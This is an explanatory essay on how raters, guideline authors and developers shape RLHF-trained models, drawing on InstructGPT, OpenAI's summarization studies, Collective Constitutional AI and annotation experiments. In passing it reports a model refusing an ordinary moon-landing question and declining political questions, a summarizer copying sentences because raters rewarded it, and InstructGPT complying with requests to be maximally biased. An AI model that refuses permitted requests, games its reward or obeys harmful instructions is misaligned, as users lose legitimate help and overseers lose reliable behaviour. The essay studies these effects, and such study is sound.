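# Whose standards a feedback-trained model reflects: raters, guideline authors or developers

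## The people between a company's policy and a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to people's judgments of its answers. The model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting pretrained model continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to be useful. The developer then pays people, called raters, labelers, annotators or tutors, to compare the model's answers, and trains the model toward the kind of answer they favored. The developer gives raters written criteria and usually finds them through another firm. So when a developer describes its model as aligned with human preferences, it is not obvious whose preferences it means.

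OpenAI's researchers asked InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 they had trained with human feedback, what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed the factors involved (the cannonball's density, what the pumpkin is made of, the distance between them) and only then gave some likely outcomes, the last of which was the pumpkin's complete destruction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents this as a mistake, since the pumpkin would most likely just explode.

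The researchers suspect that the hedging comes partly from their own instructions, which told raters to reward epistemic humility, or openness about the limits of one's knowledge. Raters may then have favored answers that hedge, and training may have reinforced the habit. If so, the model hedges partly because of the researchers' own instruction, even though they think the hedged answer is bad, and the raters may not have liked it either. The researchers call for more study of how different instructions affect a model's behavior.

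### From policy to release

A company's policy team first decides what the model should and should not do. OpenAI now publishes its policy as the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". It covers how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and stay safe. No one can tell from a policy this general which of two answers about a pumpkin to pick. Guideline authors, who are company staff and often researchers, turn it into written criteria in the form of rules, definitions and worked examples. The policy and the guidelines can overlap. OpenAI intended the Spec's first version to guide both researchers and raters as they produced training data, according to RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning*.

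Developers usually work with raters through a labeling vendor, an outside firm that recruits, trains, pays and audits the raters. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data. OpenAI's researchers selected them with a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room, so the researchers were still settling cases while the raters worked.

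The raters produced two kinds of data. They wrote good answers, which GPT-3 then learned to imitate, and they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking breaks down into pairs, so four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36. Each pair, together with the rater's choice, is a preference label. The label shows which answer the rater preferred but not why, and in some cases there is no reason that anyone else could check. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, gives an example from February 2025, when he asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote neat rhyming couplets, and the other wrote about a bowl of curved glass and a three-second memory. No fact settles which poem is better. A rater who has to choose will fall back on the written criteria or on taste, and the label doesn't record which.

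A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict the raters' choices. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). For each pair in which a rater preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, training lowers this quantity:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that the reward model assigns to the rater's actual choice. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Over many labels, preferred answers come to score higher than rejected ones. The loss depends only on the gap between scores, so a single score has no meaning by itself.

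Suppose raters prefer hedged answers to direct ones in 60 percent of pairs that are otherwise alike. The reward model's loss is then lowest when it scores hedged answers about 0.4 points higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40). It adds those points whether raters chose hedged answers out of conviction, to follow the criteria, or because those answers happened to be longer. Lambert describes this as compressing many considerations into a single number.

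In training, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version that imitated the raters' own answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists the advantages of using a separate reward model rather than the raters directly. The developer can build it with ordinary supervised learning, test it by itself, and use it to improve behavior on cases that no person has labeled. In InstructGPT's final stage, about 31,000 prompts had no human labels, and the reward model alone graded the answers. Training can turn a slight preference among the raters into a habit in the model, because the algorithm favors whatever scores higher. Finally, the company decides which trained version to release, to whom, and what to add around it.

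Some developers skip steps between the policy and the trained model. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that a popular method, Direct Preference Optimization, trains the language model on preference labels without a reward model, and that a growing family of methods uses a language model instead of human raters to rank answers. Someone still writes the criteria for that ranking.

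### "Who are we aligning to?"

Ouyang and colleagues titled a section about their own model "Who are we aligning to?", which was the first prominent statement of the question by a developer. They note that writers on alignment often refer to "human preferences" or "human values", and then describe the particular people whose preferences influenced their model.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback," OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, lists raters, researchers and customers among those whose preferences shaped the model. The raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. Their preferences were influenced by the instructions, by who gave them, and by the fact that this was a paid job. The researchers, working for OpenAI, wrote those instructions and ruled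 on edge cases. Most of the training prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website, so the model learned to do what those customers wanted. That can differ from what is good for end users. For example, a customer may want a model that keeps users on its platform for as long as possible, and the raters could not see where an answer would be used.

The researchers warn that OpenAI's customers do not represent all users of language models, let alone everyone the models affect. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted users from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which skewed the group toward the company's networks. The researchers claim only to have shown that the technique can align a model to a specific group of people for a specific application. They do not claim that raters, researchers or customers are the right group, and they think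 it is impossible to train a system that suits everyone's preferences at once.

This list is candid but leaves open how much each party counts. Coyne reads the same project as a clear case of what he calls extension, in which the raters apply the researchers' own judgment to more cases than the researchers have time for. On that view, a researcher who disagrees with a label has no reason to let it stand, and the model is aligned to the researchers. This seems right as an account of what the researchers intended, but weaker as an account of what they got. Researchers who extend their judgment through forty other people and a reward model can end up with an answer about a pumpkin that does not match that judgment at all.

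### Three meanings of "reflects"

The question is difficult partly because "aligned to" and "reflects" can each mean several things. Saying that a model reflects someone's standard can mean that the standard caused the behavior, that the behavior resembles that person's views, or that the person had the power to change it.

In an invented case, a user asks a chatbot how much to tip a hairdresser, and it replies "about 20 percent." The written criteria tell raters to answer for the United States where customs differ. A guideline author in Copenhagen, who has never tipped a hairdresser, wrote that line. The raters live in Manila and, without the criteria, would have favored a reply that first asked where the user lives. If the company retrains the model with raters from Nairobi under the same criteria, the answer stays the same, but if it removes the line and retrains, the answer changes. The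 line therefore caused the answer. The answer resembles the views of American salon customers, who had no part in the training. The head of the policy team approves the criteria and could change the answer by having the line removed. One could defensibly say that the reply reflects the standard of the guideline author, the customers or the head of the policy team.

The retraining in that story is essential. If the pretrained model would have said 20 percent anyway, because the internet holds so much American advice, then the line didn't cause the answer, even though the two match. Testing whether one party affects the model's behavior means replacing that party, holding the others fixed, and seeing whether the behavior changes.

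*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it matters who writes the criteria. The researchers trained two models with a method in which a language model compares answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. One model learned from the constitution that Anthropic, the developer, had written for its Claude models. The other learned from principles that a sample of 1,002 American adults had proposed and voted on. Everything else was the same, down to the random seed. When asked "Was the moon landing faked?", the model trained on the public's principles gave a long explanation of why the landing was real, and the other refused to answer. The model trained on the public's principles also showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Who wrote the principles clearly made a difference, but it is hard to tell how large,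 because two of the researchers had written prompts like the moon question specifically to draw the models apart, and the two models scored almost the same on tests of language and mathematics.

Other researchers have changed who does the rating. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers from a common set, then trained separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. The paired models differed by 3 to 5 percentage points in how toxic or emotionally aware their answers were. The developer's rule for handling disagreement among raters made a bigger difference. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by about 8 points more than using the majority vote did. Some of that gap may come from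 having more data, because a majority vote reduces 5,475 ratings to at most one for each of 1,761 items. The participants also worked from short definitions instead of a company's detailed criteria, so their own views probably influenced their ratings more than a commercial rater's would.

A developer can also change whose labels count without collecting new ones. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used an existing set of rated conversations and selected a panel of 145 raters that matched the US adult population on seven traits, including age, religion and education. Models trained only on the panel's labels followed the American public's constitution from the previous experiment better than models trained on all raters' labels. The panel matched the population only on those traits, and some of its raters lived in other countries.

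For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6 percent of the time, against 72.4 percent for raters whose labels they had learned from. The choice of individual raters thus seems to have mattered little. But all the raters worked under the same instructions, so the result could equally mean that the instructions largely determined their choices or that the raters were alike to begin with.

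The counterfactual test, which replaces one party and checks whether the model's behavior changes, can't always separate the parties' influence. If the criteria ask for cautious answers and the raters already prefer caution, replacing either the criteria or the raters alone may change nothing, so neither will seem to matter. In other cases, replacing either one changes the behavior, so the test can show that several parties had an influence but can't divide that influence into percentages.

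Researchers measure resemblance differently, by asking the model opinion-poll questions and comparing its answers with those of various groups. Huang and colleagues did this too, and their results show that people can choose a model's standards without making its answers more like their own. Neither model leaned measurably more than the other toward any part of the American political spectrum. But the model with the constitution chosen by the American public matched every group, from very conservative to very liberal, 2 to 3 points less closely than the model with Anthropic's. The researchers think this is because it declined political questions more often, probably as a result of the public's principles about impartiality.

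Writing the principles did not give the public power over the model either. The researchers removed statements that they judged irrelevant, hateful or badly phrased. From the rest, they kept those with the broadest agreement across opinion groups until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's list. Then they reworded each one as an instruction to a model. InstructGPT's raters were in a similar position. Early in that project, they marked whether an answer was potentially harmful. The project's researchers later replaced that question with narrower ones, such as whether an answer denigrates a protected class, because judging potential harm took too much speculation about how people would use the answers.

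## What the written criteria decide

OpenAI's researchers replaced "potentially harmful" with narrower questions, including whether an answer contains sexual content, gives harmful advice or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. Raters can answer each question with a yes or a no, but their responses don't settle whether the answer is harmful. A sex scene written for a novelist contains sexual content but may harm nobody, while a fake positive review of a restaurant could raise no flags on the list and still mislead its readers.

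A policy team decides that a model should do no harm, and guideline authors decide which questions raters answer to measure harm. The meaning of "harm" can shift between these decisions even if nobody intends it to. For InstructGPT, the same researchers made both decisions and published much of their reasoning, so readers can see where the meaning changed.

### From a goal to a question

Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that acts on its users' intentions, and they took this to mean a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. To check honesty, they would have had to compare the model's answers with what it believes, which they had no way of finding out. They measured whether its claims were true instead. Truthfulness differs from honesty, since a person can be honest and mistaken, or can say something true while trying to lie. The researchers acknowledge that their measures capture only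 a small part even of truthfulness.

Helpfulness changed as well. Raters had to infer what a user wanted from the prompt alone, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear. The researchers point out that a rater's guess may differ from what the user had in mind. The model therefore learned a contractor's reading of the user's intention.

OpenAI published part of the instructions that raters used to judge the finished models in the final evaluations. The instructions define each value and give examples. "Football" should not mean American football, and "the president" is not necessarily the president of the United States. OpenAI's authors took the opposite approach from the invented author of the tipping rule. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good answer corrects the premise, and "It's not totally clear" is a bad answer. A rater told only to reward humility could easily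 have picked the bad one.

The guidelines also include a rule for cases where helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness conflict. Usually raters should rank the more truthful and harmless answer above the more helpful one. The more helpful answer ranks higher only if it is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and does not concern a high-stakes matter such as a loan application, therapy, or medical or legal advice. If two answers are about equally helpful but go wrong in different ways, raters should rank the one more likely to harm the end user lower, and call a tie if the task doesn't make clear which one that is. For borderline cases, raters should ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

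In these few lines, someone at OpenAI decided that a mistake about a loan matters more than a mistake in a poem, and that a customer assistant is the right comparison for a chatbot. If the comparison had been "a good teacher" or "a close friend" instead, raters would probably have ranked some answers differently.

During training, the researchers had given raters the opposite priorities, with helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers wrote that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that training for them would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. They did not yet know how to do that well and left the problem for later. Different uses of a model carry different risks, and a model that learns to refuse may also refuse innocent requests.

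The resulting model usually did what users asked, even when that could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The researchers call this tendency to comply perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. It can't have come from the raters' moral views alone, because the raters were instructed to put helpfulness first, and much the same team later applied the reverse order in the evaluations. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had also trained a model under the reverse order and compared the two.

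A criterion also needs suitable training prompts to affect a model. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. The researchers suspect this happened because few of their training prompts contained a false premise. If so, raters had few chances to reward an answer that corrected one, whatever their instructions were.

### Hiring raters who agree with the authors

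Written criteria work as intended only if raters apply them roughly as the people who wrote them would, so OpenAI tested candidates before hiring them. The researchers marked a set of prompts and answers as sensitive or not, counting anything that might provoke strong negative feelings, from violent to political text, and checked how often each candidate's marks matched theirs. They also ranked several answers to the same prompt and compared each candidate's ranking with their own. They graded the answers candidates wrote to delicate prompts from 1 to 7. Finally, they asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging for sensitive speech. They used this question because they wanted a team that could recognize such speech about many groups but, for legal reasons, could not hire by demographic group.

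The soft cutoffs for candidates were about 75 percent agreement with the researchers on both the marking and the ranking, and an average grade of 6 out of 7 for writing. The researchers made the final choice by their own judgment because the last question had no right answer. Candidates did well on the three scored parts by agreeing with the researchers or by writing what the researchers liked.

The 75 percent cutoff is demanding for this kind of work. When researchers compared summaries in an earlier OpenAI project, they agreed with one another on only 73 percent of pairs. The tasks differ, so the figures are only loosely comparable, but a candidate who agreed with the researchers about as often as researchers agree with one another might have missed the cutoff.

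OpenAI told raters to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive. Coyne observes that the wording of a question can change the rater's role. A developer who asks "Which best fits company policy?" wants the rater to judge on the company's behalf, while one who asks whether the system should be able to produce a certain answer treats the rater more like a voter. OpenAI's instruction is closer to asking for the rater's own wishes, but the researchers had already picked raters whose judgments mostly matched their own.

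The test may have changed less than one would expect. OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same sources without testing them. They agreed with each other on 77.3 percent of comparisons, somewhat more often than the tested raters did, and preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often. But GPT-3 was more likely to miss the task altogether, so raters with very different views could still agree that InstructGPT was better.

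### How OpenAI's raters came to agree with its researchers

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Raters at Scale AI chose the best of four texts in each comparison. The researchers sent Scale AI a few lines of instructions for each task and about 100 comparisons that they had judged themselves. For Reddit posts, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense by itself, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the post. Scale AI taught the task to a few trusted raters and used the answers those raters agreed on to test everyone else, so most raters learned the researchers' standard indirectly.

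The researchers then judged a sample of the comparisons themselves. Two researchers picked the same text out of four 61 or 62 percent of the time. A researcher and a rater did so only 38 to 46 percent of the time, and random picking would give 25 percent. (The main text and the appendix disagree about which figure belongs to which task, but both stay within that range.)

The model learned to copy because raters rewarded copying. It copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time when summarizing Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time when summarizing news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the Reddit posts and 84 percent of the articles, which worried the researchers. They thought their instructions were partly responsible, because they had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is nearly always accurate. They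 also suspected that some raters took a shortcut and looked mainly for copying, because it is a fast way to check a summary.

An accident in the same project showed how strongly raters' judgments can carry over into a model. For the cheerful stories, the researchers had told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, however happy it was. A programming error then reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored whatever the reward model scored lowest. The training ran while the researchers slept, and when they looked, the model was writing only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The reward model had clearly learned to score such text very low, but the instruction may not have been the cause, since raters asked for happy stories might have avoided such text anyway.

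A year later, several of the same researchers returned to summarization in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They defined their task as producing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired raters because they didn't have time to make all the comparisons themselves.

The researchers began by judging many summaries and discussing their disagreements with a few raters, then wrote instructions for a larger group. During paid training, they sometimes told new raters immediately which summary they had chosen and why. Raters who agreed with the researchers often enough and worked fast enough stayed on. The researchers also ran a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements with a rater by video call. Throughout the project they repeated the task themselves to see how much each rater agreed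 with them, and fired the lowest performers.

Raters now agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time. This can't be compared directly with the 2019 figure, because the 2020 raters chose between two summaries, where random picking gives 50 percent. A rough correction is to ask how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement people covered:

corrected agreement = (p − c) / (1 − c)

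Here p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate that random picking would give.

| Project | Who agreed | Observed | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, best of four | Researcher and rater | 38–46% | 25% | 17–28% |
| 2019, best of four | Two researchers | 61–62% | 25% | 48–49% |
| 2020, better of two | Researcher and rater | 77% | 50% | 54% |
| 2020, better of two | Two researchers | 73% | 50% | 46% |

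In 2019, raters' agreement with a researcher exceeded chance by about half as much as a second researcher's did, or less. In 2020, raters agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, at least as often as a second researcher did, though their small lead is within the margin of error. The 77 percent comes from an early set of comparisons that the researchers had labeled most heavily. Across all the training data, they estimate about 73 percent agreement.

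The 2019 model learned the raters' standard, including their shortcuts, while the 2020 model came much closer to learning the researchers' standard. This was partly because the researchers taught raters their standard, and partly because raters who kept disagreeing with it risked losing the job, so later labels came from people who disagreed less. Coyne regards checking raters against the designers' own labels as a clear sign that the raters are there to extend the designers' judgment.

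The researchers seem to have settled some of their own standard by talking. They agreed with one another on about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons and 80 percent of the easiest, but on about 95 percent of those they had discussed. Much of the standard was also left out of the written criteria. The instructions for Reddit posts list six qualities of a good summary, starting with whether it captures the essence of the post, and give more weight to those near the top. They contain no firm rules for trading one quality against another, and the researchers told raters that they would learn to do this through practice and feedback.

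For news articles, the researchers told raters to care less about whether the sentences flowed, because they didn't want raters to mark down the human-written summaries, which had started out as bullet points. The criteria were therefore shaped by the available data.

Treating raters' disagreement with researchers as error can also discard good judgments. In 2019, raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to a summary written by a person, and the researchers took this as a sign that the raters were judging the wrong thing. Raters in 2020 had the same preference, but the researchers checked by hand and mostly agreed with it. Leaving out the labels of the raters who agreed least with the researchers also didn't make the reward model more accurate.

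### Changing the instructions and keeping the raters

Between 2019 and 2020 OpenAI changed the instructions, raters, supervision and size of its models, so the history can't show what the written criteria did by themselves. Isolating their effect requires drawing raters from one pool and randomly assigning them different instructions. Several teams have done this, mostly with yes-or-no labels.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a dataset should record what raters think or make them apply one belief that someone else has written down. In its experiment, 60 people judged the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group of 20 answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" A second group of 20 received detailed guidelines and judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control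 group of 20 answered the second group's question with only a short definition.

Raters who gave their personal feelings agreed on 73.9 percent of judgments, and raters with the detailed guidelines agreed on 93.7 percent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement rose from 0.20 to 0.78. The control group, which had only a short definition, agreed on 72.5 percent, no more than the personal-feelings group, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. The short definition therefore seems to have left raters with their own opinions, and only the detailed guidelines replaced them.

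If this carries over to chatbots, a policy team that gives raters a one-line principle will mostly get labels that reflect the raters' own views. Guideline authors who fill in the details can get nearly uniform labels, which then largely reflect their own view of those details. The experiment was small, covered one topic and measured only how uniformly people judged. Raters with detailed but foolish guidelines might agree just as often.

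Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in detailed guidelines because people can read them, identify the belief they encode and object to it. This works only for criteria that are written down. OpenAI's raters in 2020 learned part of their standard through corrections, so a critic who had only the document could not have objected to that part.

How guideline authors break a rule into questions also affects the outcome. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) used four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a list of restrictions on dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of people reported which features were present in a photo or comment, without knowing that there was a rule. The researchers then worked out the verdict, counting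 any banned feature as a violation. Another group read the rule and judged directly whether each photo or comment broke it. The researchers used 2,000 photos or comments for each rule, and 20 people from each group assessed each one.

The reports of people who only identified features implied more violations than other people found when judging violations directly, even though a violation depends only on the features. The difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Among the meals that people found hardest to agree on, 63 percent got significantly different verdicts from the two groups. A clear difference from the direct judgments remained when a third group reported features after being told the context, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. The people who knew the rule were also less likely to report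 11 of the 12 features. They may have been more lenient because they knew what their answer would lead to.

When the researchers trained models on each kind of label, those trained on feature reports found more violations than people did under all four rules. Guideline authors who replace a broad question with several narrow ones, as in the checklist that replaced "potentially harmful", make the combined verdict stricter as well as the judgment easier, perhaps without realizing it. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a proposal to improve preference labels by giving raters several rules in plain language and collecting a separate label for each. Someone then has to combine these labels, and the result may not match what the same raters would choose if they judged the answers as a whole.

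Even the layout of the screen can change the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people in the United States label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions and examples. Some people answered both questions on one screen, some on two screens in a row, and others answered one question for a batch of up to 50 tweets before starting on the other. People who saw a single screen labeled 26.8 percent of the tweets as hate speech, compared with 33.5 percent for people who judged the whole batch for hate speech before judging it for offensive language. The share labeled offensive ranged from 51.6 percent, again with the single screen, to 59.0 percent.

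The researchers trained separate models on the labels from each layout. The models made somewhat different predictions about new tweets, and for offensive language the single-screen models differed most. It is hard to say how much of this comes from the layout. Different people worked with each one, so some difference would have appeared even with identical screens, and models did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others. But the shares of labels did differ, and the single screen gave the lowest. The researchers suspect it is also the most common layout in practice, because it takes fewer clicks. Whoever designs the labeling page is in effect one of the guideline authors, although the company may not see the job that way.

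Preference labels probably have the same weakness. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work showing that people's ratings of answers and their rankings of the same kind of material can imply significantly different preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often have no settled preference to report and build one on the spot from cues around them. A rater's cues include the wording of the instructions and the order of the questions. In one InstructGPT evaluation, raters scored each text for toxicity before ranking the texts, and were instructed to let differences in toxicity decide the ranking whenever all the texts read plausibly. That instruction alone would have moved toxic texts down the ranking, and scoring toxicity first may have moved them down further.

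### Written principles without raters

A developer can also have a language model apply the criteria in place of raters, as Huang and colleagues did with their two constitutions. The judging model then has to interpret what the guideline authors wrote. For example, OpenAI's rule says that a much more helpful answer may win if it is only slightly less truthful. If an otherwise excellent history answer got one date wrong, a human rater who was unsure could ask in the chat room, and a researcher could settle the case for everyone. A judging model picks an answer without asking, and where it draws the line for "slightly" depends on the text it learned from and any feedback training it has had. That feedback training may have included labels from raters on an earlier project with different criteria, so those raters' standards can also affect the model's choices.

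Huang and colleagues varied only the principles. Measuring the judging model's influence would require keeping the principles fixed and replacing the model. There is some reason to expect that this would change the results. The mismatch between ratings and rankings that Kaufmann and colleagues describe appears with AI judges as well as with people. The results of Balagopalan and colleagues also suggest that a judging model trained on labels that record only which features are present could enforce a principle more strictly than the people who wrote it would.

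A judging model makes it much easier for guideline authors to change the criteria. They can edit a sentence and rerun the comparisons instead of teaching forty raters a new rule and waiting for old habits to fade. But they also lose the raters who would have told them the sentence was confusing. OpenAI's researchers amended InstructGPT's instructions when the instructions proved confusing or inconsistent, and in 2020 they wrote a list of answers to common questions from their first few raters.

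The guideline authors can still label a sample of comparisons themselves and count how often the judge agrees with them, as OpenAI did with its raters. A high agreement rate would show that the judge follows their standard on the cases they thought to include.

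## What raters decide when the criteria leave room

Raters decide the cases that the guideline authors didn't anticipate. In one comparison from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preference labels, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. One answer says belief in God can be good for the friend, and the other asks how the user wants to persuade them. The first answer is better if a chatbot should balance both sides of a controversy, and the second is better if it should help users with what they ask. The rater picked the first.

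*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls this latitude discretion, a term from law. Judges also weigh principles that conflict in a particular case. But judges usually explain their decisions and other courts can correct them, whereas a rater's reasons are lost and a trained model can repeat the choice in millions of conversations. The paper compares current practice to a kangaroo court. That seems too harsh for a project like InstructGPT, where raters could ask researchers about difficult cases. The comparison fits better where a company collects labels and never looks at how raters settled conflicts.

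### When a rater has a choice

To find out when raters have discretion, Buyl and colleagues compare two answers, A and B, under each principle separately. For a principle c, they record p(c) = 1 if A fits the principle better, p(c) = −1 if B does, and p(c) = 0 if neither clearly does. Every pair of answers is then a case of consensus, conflict or indifference:

- Consensus: p(c) is not 0 for at least one principle, and no two principles favor different answers.
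- Conflict: p(c) = 1 for one principle and −1 for another.
- Indifference: p(c) = 0 for every principle.

Suppose the principles are to be helpful, avoid harm and refer users to experts. "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful than "See a doctor," but only "See a doctor" refers the user to an expert, so the principles conflict. A rater who picks the aspirin response has decided that helpfulness matters more here. When the principles favor neither response, the rater still has to pick one, but the principles can't explain the choice.

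Guideline authors can't eliminate both indifference and conflict by adding principles. A new principle will reduce indifference by applying to some pairs that no principle covered before, but it will also increase conflict by favoring the other answer in some pairs where there was consensus. Removing or narrowing a controversial principle does the reverse.

When there is consensus, a rater who follows the principles has nothing to decide. The researchers call it arbitrary if the rater picks the other answer anyway:

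arbitrariness = (consensus pairs in which the rater picked the disfavored answer) / (consensus pairs in which the rater picked an answer)

For conflicts, they measure how often the rater sides with principle c against principle d:

S(c, d) = (pairs in which c and d favor different answers and the rater picked c's) / (pairs in which c and d favor different answers and the rater picked one)

They then rank the principles much as chess ratings rank players. They give each principle a weight w, choosing the weights so that σ(w(c) − w(d)) comes as close as possible to S(c, d), where σ is the function that turns reward scores into probabilities. If there are only two principles, and a rater sides with "avoid harm" over "be helpful" in 73 percent of the cases where the two conflict, "avoid harm" gets a weight 1 point higher.

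Finally, the researchers compare two parties, such as a group of raters and a model, by the share of principle pairs they rank in opposite order. This share, called the discrepancy, is 0 percent for identical rankings, about 50 percent for unrelated ones and 100 percent for reversed ones.

### What raters did in two public datasets

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to 2,354 pairs of answers from the part of HH-RLHF about avoiding harm, and to 16,422 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University. Neither dataset comes with a complete list of the principles behind it, so they borrowed 21 statements that Huang and colleagues had used to start their public consultation, such as "The AI should not endorse torture, slavery, or cruelty." They used GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, to judge which answer in each pair fit each statement better.

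The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. In the rest, they either agreed or favored neither option. Raters also had to choose for themselves in the latter case, so under these principles they decided at least 15 to 20 percent of pairs on their own.

When the principles agreed on a pair, raters went against them 28.9 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4 percent of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. The two projects had given raters different amounts of guidance, which may explain part of the gap. Anthropic, whose raters produced HH-RLHF, made nearly the opposite choice from OpenAI. In a passage that Buyl and colleagues quote, Anthropic's researchers (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) wrote that they "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" to define helpfulness and harmfulness. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be worth about as much as a smaller,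 more thoroughly checked dataset.

The PKU-SafeRLHF raters, by contrast, checked each answer against 19 categories of harm, and an answer that was harmless in all of them always counted as safer than one that wasn't. They departed from the consensus half as often. But the prompts, the answers and the raters also differed between the projects, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference came from the categories.

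Coyne would say that Anthropic relies on the crowd as evidence, because raters' combined judgment might reveal what is harmful better than the researchers' own. He distinguishes this from giving raters authority, which would give the company a reason to follow their decisions even when it thinks they are mistaken. In his view, nobody gains that authority just by working as a rater. Raters might have it as a group if they were a random or representative sample of the public and the company agreed to be bound by them. Letting raters use their intuitions gives them influence over the model but does not by itself meet either condition.

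"Arbitrary" is a strong word for the raters' departures from the consensus. A pair counts as a case of consensus even if only one of the 21 statements favors an answer and the other 20 favor neither. The raters had never seen the statements and may have followed standards that the list leaves out. The consensus also depends on how GPT-4o interpreted each statement. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues point out that people who share a value can still disagree about what counts as violating it. Their example is the claim that immigrants are to blame for all our problems, which some people consider hate speech and others a legitimate expression of frustration. A rater who read such a sentence differently from GPT-4o would have seemed to ignore the principle against racism.

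The measure depends heavily on the judge. When asked which answer was better overall, GPT-4o went against its own consensus in less than 1 percent of pairs from either dataset. Among models from other companies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against GPT-4o's consensus in 9.3 percent of the HH-RLHF pairs and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6 percent, both much less often than people did. People may be less consistent than models, or these models may interpret the statements in similar ways.

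When principles conflicted, the HH-RLHF raters most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They least often favored being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. They did not favor any principle in every conflict. Raters worked on this part of the data to make the model less harmful, so helpfulness may have ranked low because of the task rather than because they cared little about it.

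PKU-SafeRLHF contains better evidence that the question raters are asked affects their choices. It has separate labels for which answer is more helpful, which is safer and which is better overall. The ranking of principles behind the "more helpful" labels differed from the ranking behind the overall labels on 25.6 percent of pairs of principles, and the "safer" ranking differed on 32.1 percent. Even when the criteria leave raters a choice, the guideline authors influence that choice by deciding what to ask.

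### Whether models learn the raters' priorities

Raters' discretion affects users only if the model learns it in training. Buyl and colleagues tested this with two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They first trained each on the preference labels to make a reward model. On HH-RLHF, the Llama reward model ranked 14.3 percent of the 210 possible pairs of the 21 principles, or about 30 pairs, in the opposite order from the raters. The Mistral reward model differed on 20.5 percent. On PKU-SafeRLHF, both differed from the raters' overall preferences on about 16 percent of pairs, which was less than the raters' own judgments of helpfulness or safety did.

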